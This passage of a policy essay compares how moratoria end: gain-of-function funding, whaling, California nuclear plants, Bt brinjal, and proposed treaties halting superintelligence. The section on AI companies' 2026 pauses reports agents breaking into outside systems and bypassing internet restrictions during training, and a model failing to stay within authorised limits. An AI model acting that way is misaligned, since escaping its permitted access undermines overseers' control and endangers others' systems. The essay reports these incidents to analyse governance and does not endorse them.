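The words "at least" made this clause weaker than the one from 2014. Under the earlier clause, a new policy would end the pause, whereas the later one only prevented the pause from ending sooner. FLI's phrase "not lifted before" also doesn't commit anyone to lifting the pause once the condition is met.

The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025. Reason (2025) reported later that month that officials had still not released a policy and that NIH appeared to be still funding risky virology. The White House office approved a policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that poses the highest risks "without commensurate benefits", according to the health department's preparedness agency (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*).

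NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects suspended even after the policy was completed, until agencies had published guidance and set up an independent review body. Agencies had 120 days for the guidance and 90 days for the review body. Counting from the policy's approval, the longer period ends on 17 November 2026.

Officials can then start sorting the flagged projects. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that potentially dangerous research may still get federal money after a review of its risks and benefits. Research that officials classify as dangerous cannot get that money, so for some scientists the suspension will have led to a prohibition. However, Trump's order required the policy to provide for its own review at least every four years. The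 prohibition also covers only federal support, and Jones Day (2026) quotes the policy's acknowledgement that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research by all American organisations.

The dispute over the new policy is partly about whether some experiments are too risky however competent the people doing them are. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the policy's position that some research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Allen Segal of ASM, the American microbiologists' society, told CIDRAP that the country should instead invest in "facilities and training" to make sure people do the work safely.

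### Commercial whaling, from 1982

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* required members to keep the decision "under review, based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 they had to assess the decision's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch ..." (quoted in California Coastal Commission, 2010).

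The commission therefore had to carry out an assessment and consider the result. The clause didn't specify how far a stock had to recover, and members could consider new catch limits and reject them without violating the clause.

By 1990 the commission's scientists had assessed some stocks. They also spent years designing a procedure for setting safe catch limits from past catches and estimates of current numbers. They tested it in computer simulations covering a century of whaling, including cases where the data were badly wrong. The procedure would allow no hunting of a stock below 54% of its original size. Their committee recommended it unanimously, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 when the commission wouldn't act on it.

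The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial catch limit. Most members wanted a system of inspectors and observers in place first, and talks about it stalled in the 2000s. Even members who accepted the procedure's equations had good reason to doubt that whalers would obey the limits, because Russian scientists had revealed in the early 1990s that Soviet fleets had secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported.

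For many governments, though, inspection wasn't the main issue. The California Coastal Commission traces the moratorium to public outrage in the 1970s over the commercial slaughter of whales, and people outraged by the slaughter itself have no reason to change their minds when stocks recover. The International Whaling Commission's report for 1999–2000 records that it again declined to let Japanese coastal communities take 50 minke whales as a temporary measure. Some whales off Japan belonged to a depleted population, but concern about numbers alone doesn't easily explain this refusal.

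The voting rule also made the halt difficult to end. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so a little over a quarter of voting members can keep the limits at zero. In 2006 the members voted 33 to 32 for a non-binding declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, which was far short of the three-quarters needed to resume whaling. Some governments might have voted differently if whaling had depended on the result.

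By 2018 the whaling countries would have lost even under a simple-majority rule. Japan proposed a way to resume limited commercial whaling that year and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the commission the following year and now hunts commercially in its own waters. Norway was never bound by the moratorium because it had formally objected in 1982, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. The moratorium has survived for 40 years partly because the governments most determined to end it could resume whaling while it stayed in place.

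### New nuclear plants in California, from 1976

In 1976, California's legislature barred new nuclear power plants until someone solved the problem of disposing of their waste. Under the law, which LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* reproduces, the state's Energy Commission must find that "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission must then report its findings and reasons to the legislature. The law exempted the Diablo Canyon and San Onofre plants.

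This clause specifies more than most AI proposals do. It says who decides, requires reasons and gives elected politicians a chance to intervene. A companion section makes the approval of fuel reprocessing a condition for plants that need it. Under that section, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, the legislature may "disaffirm" the commission's findings, which stand if legislators do nothing. A ballot measure proposed in 2012, which never became law, would have extended the bar to existing plants and reversed this default. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The California Nuclear Waste Act* (2013) described a ban that would last until the commission made its findings "and the Legislature affirms" them.

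The halt doesn't block the work needed to end it, because engineers can develop a waste repository without building another reactor in California, and there is plenty of existing waste to test it on. But the state can't meet the condition by itself. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national repository in 1987, but Nevada fought the project and the federal government stopped funding it in the early 2010s. Finland has since dug a deep repository for its own used fuel. That might help show that the technology works, but California's law would still require an American agency to approve the technology.

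The Energy Commission found in 1978 that the condition was unmet and has not found otherwise since. The companion section was still in the code in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*. It lets the commission keep processing applications for new plants, so a developer wouldn't have to start from nothing if the bar were lifted.

The law also shows that a clause may not reveal its drafters' motives. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so a state law based on fear of accidents would have been invalid. When power companies challenged California's law, the state argued that its concern was economic, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down early and leave customers to cover the cost. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted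 this purpose and declined to look for the legislators' real motives. Some legislators may well have cared mainly about safety, but they had a legal reason to write a condition about waste.

### A genetically modified aubergine in India, from 2010

Bt brinjal is an aubergine with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain caterpillars. India's regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, cleared it for commercial growing in October 2009. Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, then held public consultations in seven cities. According to the Centre for Science and Environment's *Moratorium on Bt brinjal*, he overruled the committee on 9 February 2010 and pointed out that scientists disagreed about how to test the crop's safety.

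Ramesh's decision, which appears in Outlook India's *A Moratorium On The Release Of Bt-Brinjal*, imposed a moratorium on the crop until independent studies had established its long-term safety. In an answer to parliament, Ramesh repeated that the studies had to establish this "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". He didn't say how anyone would measure this satisfaction or what level would be enough.

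*India says no for now to first GM vegetable* reported that the moratorium had no stated length. Ramesh told reporters that the moratorium was a chance to set up an independent authority that would do its own safety testing, not a delayed acceptance. In 2013 the government introduced a bill to create a biotechnology regulator, but it lapsed in parliament the following year.

The existing committee consulted experts in April 2011. Several recommended a limited release of seeds under strict supervision to see how the crop performed. Others wanted more studies of its long-term effects on health and biodiversity. Natarajan, who had succeeded Ramesh as minister, told parliament that there was no consensus and that the final decision would take longer. The supervised release would have been the kind of exemption that critics of an AI halt ask for, because researchers cannot observe a crop's long-term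 effects on farms while planting it there is banned.

Natarajan also described the condition differently. In her answer, the moratorium would last until independent studies established that Bt brinjal was safe, and she did not mention the public or professionals. Under her version, good studies might have been enough, whatever the public thought of them. She may have been abbreviating the policy rather than changing it, and the same may be true of whoever replaced "will" with "can" in FLI's condition.

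Farmers in neighbouring Bangladesh began growing Bt brinjal commercially in 2014, so there is now field experience that Ramesh didn't have when he made his decision. India still had its moratorium in 2025. It is hard to say whether the evidence from Bangladesh would satisfy the condition, because Ramesh never said who should decide.

### The AI companies' own halts in 2026

The companies intended much shorter halts when they stopped some of their own work in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare the company's latest models for release. The largest planned reinforcement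 learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Six days after restarting that run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

Four weeks after the restart, OpenAI stopped again. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This halt was wider than August's because it included testing and some uses of models OpenAI had already trained.

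OpenAI's training pause had a reopening condition. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The reported condition has no date, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met, based on its own confidence. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

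Anthropic's halts were narrower. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes how the company stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of tasks that a model practises on, so the company could pause the riskier ones and keep training on the rest.

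Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic could have ended a pause under its old pledge by building the missing safeguards, but under its new policy, whether it pauses at all depends partly on how close its rivals are. If two companies with the same policy were equally advanced, neither would have to pause, even if both knew they lacked adequate safeguards. This is the race that FLI complained about in 2023, and a single company can't solve it by improving its own condition.

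The events of that summer are consistent with the change. A company can stop some of its training for a few weeks without losing much ground. The MIRI team estimated that the US leads China by six months, and a two-week pause would use up only about 8% of that lead. But OpenAI's closest rivals are American, and its lead over them is probably much smaller, so a long voluntary pause would do more harm to its position.

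### What the halts that ended had in common

The table leaves out the companies' shorter suspensions, since the reports of them give lengths of time rather than conditions.

| Halt | What would end it | Judge | Target or review date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Attempts to evaluate the hazards; some questions resolved | None named; in practice the scientists and NIH | Conference in early 1975 | Ended after about 2 years, with graded rules |
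| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new policy | US government | Less than a year | Ended after 38 months, with case-by-case review |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | A new policy, and later also guidance and a review body | US government | 120 days for the policy | Policy arrived after 14 months and prohibited the most dangerous research |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | An assessment of stocks, then a vote for new limits | Whaling commission, by three-quarters | 1990 | Still in force 40 years after the first zero limits |
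| California nuclear plants, 1976 | A demonstrated and federally approved way to dispose of waste | State Energy Commission | None | Still in force after 48 years, in January 2025 |
| Bt brinjal, 2010 | Independent studies that satisfy the public and professionals | None named | None | Still in force after 15 years, in 2025 |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | None reported | In force in late September 2026 |

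Halting only a few activities doesn't seem to guarantee a quick end. Ramesh's moratorium was probably the narrowest of all, covering a single genetically modified vegetable, but it did not end quickly. The other two cases do fit the idea that narrow halts end sooner: Berg's group stopped two types of experiment, and the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus.

Naming someone to judge whether the condition had been met wasn't enough to end a halt either. The whaling and nuclear clauses both named a judge, and those halts have lasted decades, while Berg's group named none and its halt was over in two years.

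Deadlines had even less effect, because none had an automatic consequence. The funding stayed frozen when officials missed their targets in 2015 and 2025, and the whaling limits stayed at zero after the 1990 deadline passed. Missed deadlines did give critics something definite to complain about, as Reason's coverage shows. Anyone who wants a deadline to have an effect would have to specify what happens when it passes.

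The content of the condition matters more. Both halts that ended required people to do something, such as hold a conference or write a policy, rather than establish that the activity was safe. The whaling moratorium is the exception, since its clause also required only an assessment and a decision, but the moratorium has not ended.

Whaling differs from the other cases because most of the people making the decision came to oppose it, or at least didn't want it enough to bring it back. The biologists at Asilomar wanted to do their experiments, and the agencies behind the 2014 pause had been funding the research they stopped. In both cases, people who wanted to resume also had the power to meet the condition. California's Energy Commission can't approve a waste repository on behalf of the federal government, whatever the commission wants. India's regulator wanted to approve Bt brinjal, but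 the minister had taken over the decision.

If this explanation is right, the quick endings are only weak evidence that resuming was safe. A judge who wants to resume will tend to find that the condition has been met, especially when it is as loose as "some resolution". Recombinant DNA experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than Berg's group had feared, but nobody at Asilomar could have been sure of that. OpenAI's September condition also has a judge that wants to resume and a standard that the judge can meet by its own efforts.

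### Unmet conditions and changed reasons

Only one of the three lasting halts, California's, is still in force simply because its condition is unmet. The United States has no approved way of disposing of high-level nuclear waste, and the state's commission would have to stretch the law to find that it does. The condition looks attainable, though, and the delay is at least as much political as scientific. The federal government might be nearer to an approved repository if Nevada's politicians had not opposed the project so effectively.

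Scientists developed the cautious method for setting whale catch limits that many people had thought was missing, but the halt on commercial whaling continued. Its defenders can fairly answer that the clause promised only an assessment, and that the Soviet fraud made inspections necessary. But later declarations and votes were about whether commercial whaling should be allowed at all, which counting whales can't settle. The signatories of FLI's 2025 statement could split in the same way once the science is done, since some of them, like Moore, object to superintelligence itself.

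Bt brinjal falls between the two. The experts were still divided in 2011, so the condition was unmet then. Since then, India has had neither the independent authority Ramesh wanted nor an agreed way to tell whether the public was satisfied. An outsider can't know whether the condition is still unmet because of the evidence or only because nobody has the job of checking.

The 2025 funding suspension went differently from all of these. Officials did what the order required, and the result was a prohibition on the most dangerous work. People who support a pause expecting it to end in better rules should allow for this possibility, since the rule writers may conclude that no rules would make the activity acceptable.

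### How much five cases can show

A pattern in so few cases could easily be a coincidence. Leaving aside the unfinished suspension of 2025 and OpenAI's pause, two of the five halts ended. There are ten ways to choose two cases from five, so a feature that two of them shared by chance would have a 1 in 10 chance of matching exactly the two that ended. Someone who tried ten unrelated features of this kind would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one perfect match. The match therefore adds little support to the explanation about judges who want to resume, which is plausible because of what we know about each case.

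The cases illustrate why a constant yearly chance of ending is a poor model. Two of the five halts ended, both within their first four years. The five spent a combined 17 years in that early period, so the rate of ending was 2/17, or about 12% a year. The other three then went about another 91 years combined without ending, up to the last dates given in the table. If the rate had stayed at 12%, the chance of that would have been well below 1 in 10,000.

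One would expect this if some conditions are much harder to meet than others, since the easy cases end early and only the hard ones remain. But these rates are poor forecasts because the five cases are not a random sample. People write about the whaling moratorium because it has lasted so long, and they write less about a six-month pause that ended on time, so the true share of halts that end early is probably higher than two in five.

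None of the cases closely resembles a ban on superintelligence. People had decades of experience with whales and reactors before those halts began. Recombinant DNA comes closest, since scientists stopped experiments whose results nobody had seen. But only a few laboratories could do them, the scientists in them mostly knew each other, and a two-year delay cost them little compared with the sums at stake in AI. An accident with a modified bacterium could have been terrible, yet few people thought it would end human control of the world.

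The wording of FLI's 2025 statement is closest to Ramesh's. Both require scientists to be convinced and the public to agree, but neither includes a way to determine whether those conditions have been met. India's moratorium covered a finished product that the country's own regulator had already approved, yet it was still in place fifteen years later.

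## Who decides that the condition has been met?

Ramesh never said who would decide whether the public and the professionals were satisfied with Bt brinjal. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement sets two conditions but names nobody to rule on them, and Hardin's press release names nobody either. A company could therefore claim that scientists had reached a consensus, campaigners could deny it, and neither would have to give way. If a legislature copied the statement's wording into law, the dispute would probably end up in court, where people trained in law would have to decide how broad a "broad scientific consensus" must be.

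### An "FDA for AI"

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described a possible judge in his debate with Dean Ball the following month. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI". According to the transcript from The Cognitive Revolution, it would work roughly like this:

1. The government lists the harms that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons.
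2. The company measures its system's risks and benefits and argues that the harms are small enough.
3. Independent experts "who don't have money on the line" weigh the benefits against the harms. Company employees could not serve.
4. If the experts aren't convinced, they reject the system, and the company can come back with a better case.

Ball objected that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover useful systems, such as one that solved the open problems of mathematics without threatening anybody. He expected that lawmakers would in practice ban whatever model was two generations away. Tegmark replied that such a law wouldn't need to define superintelligence, but somebody would still have to decide which systems need approval. He would include any system that "some plausible experts" think could cause harm, so experts would control both who has to apply and who gets permission.

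This test differs from the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement. A dozen experts could approve a system that most AI researchers considered unsafe, or reject one that most considered safe. They would also approve one system at a time, so nobody would have to announce that the whole prohibition was over. Tegmark's experts would ask whether a system was "a net positive for the American people". That standard allows large benefits to make up for some danger, and it leaves out people in other countries whom the system might endanger. His account also has no step for public buy-in.

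Ball thought the comparison with the FDA was "not really very good". Even the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who had signed the statement, disliked an FDA-style regulator, because he thinks patients should have a right to try medicines that might save their lives. He might accept one for AI if nothing better were available. But he thought the analogy's popularity supported Ball's view that the statement will be hard to turn into policy.

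### MIRI's two councils

MIRI's researchers have drafted two agreements that do name a judge, and the judges are very different.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book, would create an international agency run by a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would each have a seat. The countries that join the treaty would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread across the world's regions. Each member would have one vote and no veto.

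The agency's technical staff would propose changes to the limits on AI training. The council would then have 24 hours to reach consensus. If it didn't, a simple majority of those voting would decide. If all 15 members voted, eight could raise the limits. Since the council could meet with only ten members present, six votes might be enough.

Raising the limits would not make superintelligence legal, because Article I of the treaty bans it separately. Changing that article requires an amendment. A third of the member countries must support considering the amendment, and any country can then defeat it by objecting. So eight governments could allow training runs far larger than today's, but any one government could keep superintelligence banned indefinitely.

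Opponents of a very large increase in the limits could argue that it changed the purpose of the article on training, which would also require an amendment. But the Executive Council handles disputes, so the majority that voted for the increase would probably hear the complaint. The drafters made amendments difficult in order to resist short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. But they also let a simple majority relax the thresholds without an amendment, so this protection doesn't cover the part of the treaty that developers would most want to change.

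*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the later draft, proposes a council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to every decision, and either can veto the technical officials. The council can amend any article by itself. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. The two governments could add members, though MIRI's summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just these two.

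| Decision | Book's treaty | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limits on training | A majority of the votes cast, so eight if all 15 members vote | The United States and China both accept |
| Exempt a particular activity, such as a safety test | The agency's head deems it safe and two-thirds of the council agree | The technical body's head deems it safe and neither country vetoes it |
| Allow superintelligence | No member country objects | The United States and China both agree |

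The book's treaty would require ten votes to exempt one safety experiment but only eight to raise the limits for everyone.

Under the later agreement, the United States and China could together permit superintelligence over the objections of every other government, although nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in other countries. The drafters argue that the small council reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties must consent. That is probably true, but a world that had given up AI development for decades might not accept a decision by two governments to resume it.

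MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its agreement to a military alliance between rivals, such as the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Nazi Germany. The alliance would be temporary, giving people time to solve the problems of superintelligence "so that the halt can be concluded". The paper suggests that one of the two governments could be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other had only enough doubt to pause. If they still differed that much when new evidence arrived, the more frightened government would in effect decide when the halt ended, because both must agree to end it.

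The comparison with wartime is weakest on this point. Everybody could see in 1945 that Germany had surrendered, but allies against superintelligence might spend decades disagreeing about whether the threat had passed.

### Leaving without lifting the halt

Both of MIRI's drafts have no end date and let a country leave with 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. No judge has to agree that the events were extraordinary. But the country must first hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it later worked towards superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

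These terms would stop a country from reopening by withdrawing, provided that it cooperates. Under the later agreement, the council would have to approve where the chips went, so if the United States decided to leave, it would need to settle this with China, the council's only other initial member. It's hard to imagine Washington waiting for that approval. *An International Agreement* acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The paper mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, but the draft doesn't require them.

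In practice, either of the two leading powers could probably end the halt by withdrawing. A smaller country that tried this would be much easier to stop.

### How other treaties end

Finke looked for a better model in eight existing treaties and treaty groups. They cover nuclear arsenals, warships, missile defences, biological weapons, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None states criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out what happens if one country wants to leave early.

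Several of these treaties have ended anyway:

- The United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their nuclear weapons, by five years shortly before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now run out.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush said that it stopped his government from developing defences against terrorists and rogue states.
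- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any signatory end it after a minimum period by giving two years' notice, with no reason required. Japan eventually gave notice.

These limits ended without anyone having to show that nuclear missiles or battleships had become less dangerous. None of the eight treaties made its own end depend on evidence of safety.

If a treaty has no terms for ending it, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies some rules. Finke quotes three of its articles, including Articles 54 and 56. Article 54 lets the parties end a treaty if all of them consent, which would give every country in a worldwide halt a veto over ending it. Under Article 56, a country can't leave a treaty on its own if the treaty has no provision for termination or withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it.

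Under Article 62, a country can rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties didn't foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks one likely example is a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than its members have.

That example might fail the test, because the parties would almost certainly have foreseen it. MIRI's drafts devote an article to stopping such countries. A breakthrough in alignment might fail for the same reason, since the parties to a treaty against "premature" superintelligence plainly anticipate that the science could mature. The more carefully the drafters describe what might change, the less Article 62 can help if it does, so they would need to write their own terms for reopening.

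### Finke's four tests

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a halt by four tests: accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty, and precedent. An accurate condition should track the real risk even when somebody is trying to manipulate it. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom governments keep, including a plausible way out if they change their minds. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

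He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, for a scenario in which the NATO countries and China have signed, the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and no government can switch off another's AI. The signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect it to bring large economic gains. That fear makes them more willing to accept inspections and untried arrangements. The expected gains make accuracy more valuable, because a halt that outlasted the danger would be expensive.

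| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
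| Conditions that a later body will specify | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

"Preparedness" includes research on AI safety and society's ability to cope with AI. It gets the only high grade for accuracy. Its medium grade for verifiability seems too high, because researchers are far from agreeing on the risks.

Finke ranks the tests but doesn't give them weights, and the best condition depends on the weights. Suppose a high grade is worth two points, a medium grade one and a low grade none. If all four tests count equally, a fixed time limit comes first with five points, and progress in preparedness gets four. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, progress in preparedness comes first with 13 points, and the time limit gets nine. Governments that care mainly about getting the science right would choose differently from governments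 that want a simple, familiar treaty.

His recommendation combines the two. A new organisation, founded at the start of a five-year halt, would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the signatories couldn't agree to the conditions in time, they could extend the halt for two years or end it.

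The precedent for deciding the details later is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. Its members first committed to research, and two years later agreed on binding restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would instead impose restrictions immediately, because AI moves too fast for governments to wait, and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later. One advantage is that the organisation could see how safety research fared under the halt before setting those conditions.

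He acknowledges that a known end date has drawbacks. Developers who expected the halt to lapse could spend the five years preparing for a burst of training, and lobbyists would know when to press governments not to renew it.

A country could also leave early, with four months' notice, after extraordinary events. Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match its members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the newcomer finished. He would leave this clause out if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. Under his proposal, a departing country is meant to be able to compete with the newcomer, while under MIRI's it has to give up its chips.

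### What each judge stands to gain

Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy a condition, whatever it was intended to mean. These companies could try to influence whoever judges whether the condition has been met, and so could people who want the pause to last. The judges also have interests of their own.

A developer that judges its own condition, as OpenAI did with its September pause, normally gains from reopening. The exception is a company that is ahead when the halt begins. If customers can keep using existing models, as *An International Agreement* would allow, the leader can go on selling the best product while no rival may lawfully train a better one. It might favour conditions that are slow to meet, or that only a very large company could meet. Finke encourages AI companies to develop their current model-release rules into sufficient conditions for reopening.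 These companies have useful knowledge, but each would have a reason to propose tests that suited its own models.

A body that enforces the halt has the opposite bias, toward keeping it in place. The agency in the book's treaty would have divisions for tracking chips and controlling research, and its staff could lose their jobs if the halt ended. They would also take the blame for a disaster after reopening, but hardly anyone would blame them if the halt prevented the discovery of a cure. This bias might be weaker if development resumed as a single monitored project, since inspectors would still have plenty of work.

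Enforcers can be biased towards reopening too, because some may hope to work for AI companies later. In MIRI's drafts, the head of the technical staff serves four years and needs the council's support for a second term. Under the later agreement, that requires the support of both Washington and Beijing, so a head who wanted to stay would have reason not to press for a finding that either disliked. MIRI partly guards against biased officials by leaving the final decision to governments and requiring the technical body to pass all its information to the United States and China unfiltered.

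Members of an expert council might also have a stake in the decision. Alignment researchers could lose funding once people considered the problem solved, while others might be impatient to try experiments they had waited years for, as the biologists at Asilomar were. Finke argues that even honest experts may be more or less cautious than the governments they advise, or may worry about extinction when a government is mainly worried about unemployment. Governments might refuse to join a treaty that let such a council overrule them.

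He suggests that how much this matters depends on what the council is asked. It could estimate the probability of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, and its answer could then depend heavily on its members' temperaments. Or governments could give it a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and ask only whether anyone had solved them. One problem might be to build a highly capable model whose outputs researchers could explain completely in concepts that people understand. Experts would have less room for bias in checking a solution, but whoever wrote the list would already have made most of the important judgments.

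A government's interest in reopening depends on whether it is ahead in AI. The MIRI team admits that its agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A country that was behind could use a long halt to catch up in chips and skilled people, then declare the condition met. The leader would have a reason to reopen sooner, while its advantage was still large.

The public is an attractive judge because it has no budget to defend and bears much of the risk. But voters can end a pause too early after an expensive advertising campaign, or keep a safe technology paused because they fear for their jobs.

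Requiring approval from judges with opposite biases is one way to limit the damage either bias can do. Finke's plan does something like this. A specialist organisation proposes the conditions, and governments decide whether to accept them. But each extra approval makes deadlock more likely, and what happens then depends on the treaty's default.

### Nine votes to six

Suppose a 15-member council like the one in the book's treaty votes on whether to end a halt. All the members have seen the same evidence, and none abstain. The table shows the result for two possible splits under four sets of rules.

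| Rule | Nine want to end it, six to keep it | Six want to end it, nine to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| It continues unless a majority lifts it | Ends | Continues |
| It continues unless everyone agrees to lift it | Continues | Continues |
| It expires unless a majority renews it | Ends | Continues |
| It expires unless everyone agrees to renew it | Ends | Ends |

With majority voting, the default makes no difference, because one side always has at least eight of the 15 votes. If everybody has to agree, the default decides the outcome whenever members disagree. A single member could keep a halt going against 14 others if it continues by default, or end one that 14 others wanted to renew if it expires by default.

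MIRI's later agreement continues unless both council members agree to change it, which favors the more worried government. Finke's recommended halt seems to end after five years if the signatories agree on neither conditions nor an extension, so it favors the least worried government. A government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend. Finke also mentions a variation in which a chosen group of signatories could move the agreement to its next phase without unanimous support.

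A larger council that votes by majority may also make fewer mistakes. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of judging correctly whether superintelligence would be safe, and the members' errors are independent. If it is safe, a council of two that must be unanimous will approve it 81% of the time (0.9²). A unanimous council of 15 will approve it about 21% of the time (0.9^15), while a council of 15 that votes by majority will almost certainly approve it. If it is dangerous, the council of two will wrongly approve it 1% of the time, and the majority-vote council of 15 will do so about once in 30,000 decisions.

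These figures strongly favour the larger council, but the errors would not be fully independent. Fifteen governments would probably read the same reports from the same technical staff, and a report that misled one would mislead most of them. If all 15 always made the same mistakes, they would wrongly approve a dangerous system 10% of the time under any voting rule. Their votes might also reflect alliances and trade deals more than their views on AI.

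### Who has to prove what?

The default also determines which side has to provide evidence. If a halt continues until somebody lifts it, people who want to build superintelligence have to show that it is safe. If the halt instead expires unless renewed, its supporters have to show that the danger remains.

Suppose a cautious council acts only when it is at least 95% sure that acting is right, and its members put the probability that superintelligence is now safe at 70%. That is too low for the council to lift a halt that continues by default. But if the halt expires by default, the council would have to be 95% sure of danger to renew it, and it sees only a 30% chance. The halt would end, even though the evidence and the council's caution were the same. Under this standard, the outcome depends on the default whenever the probability of safety is between 5% and 95%, and estimates for superintelligence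 could easily stay in that range for decades.

An expiry date doesn't have to favour reopening, though. The treaty could require the council to renew the halt whenever it judged the chance of danger to be above 5%. People who wanted to reopen would then need to be as persuasive as they would under a halt with no end date, but the council would still have to vote.

MIRI's two drafts have opposite defaults for medium-sized training runs (10^22 to 10^24 FLOP). Under the book's treaty, a developer may start if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, though the agency can keep extending the deadline. Under the later agreement, nobody may start without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A backlog of applications could therefore let unexamined training go ahead under the first draft and stop harmless training under the second.

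Deadlock doesn't freeze AI capabilities either, since better algorithms would let developers achieve more under the same ceiling on training. Under the later agreement, the head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore veto a necessary lasting cut as well as a reckless increase.

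A halt on superintelligence is easier to defend if it continues by default than if it expires, because a council that wrongly keeps the halt can vote again next year, while one that wrongly lifts it may never get another chance. But if lifting the halt requires unanimous consent, one government can prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety. On a council of 15, a two-thirds rule would avoid both extremes, since reopening would need ten votes and six members could block it. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept a rule that lets other countries outvote them, and either could leave after losing a vote.
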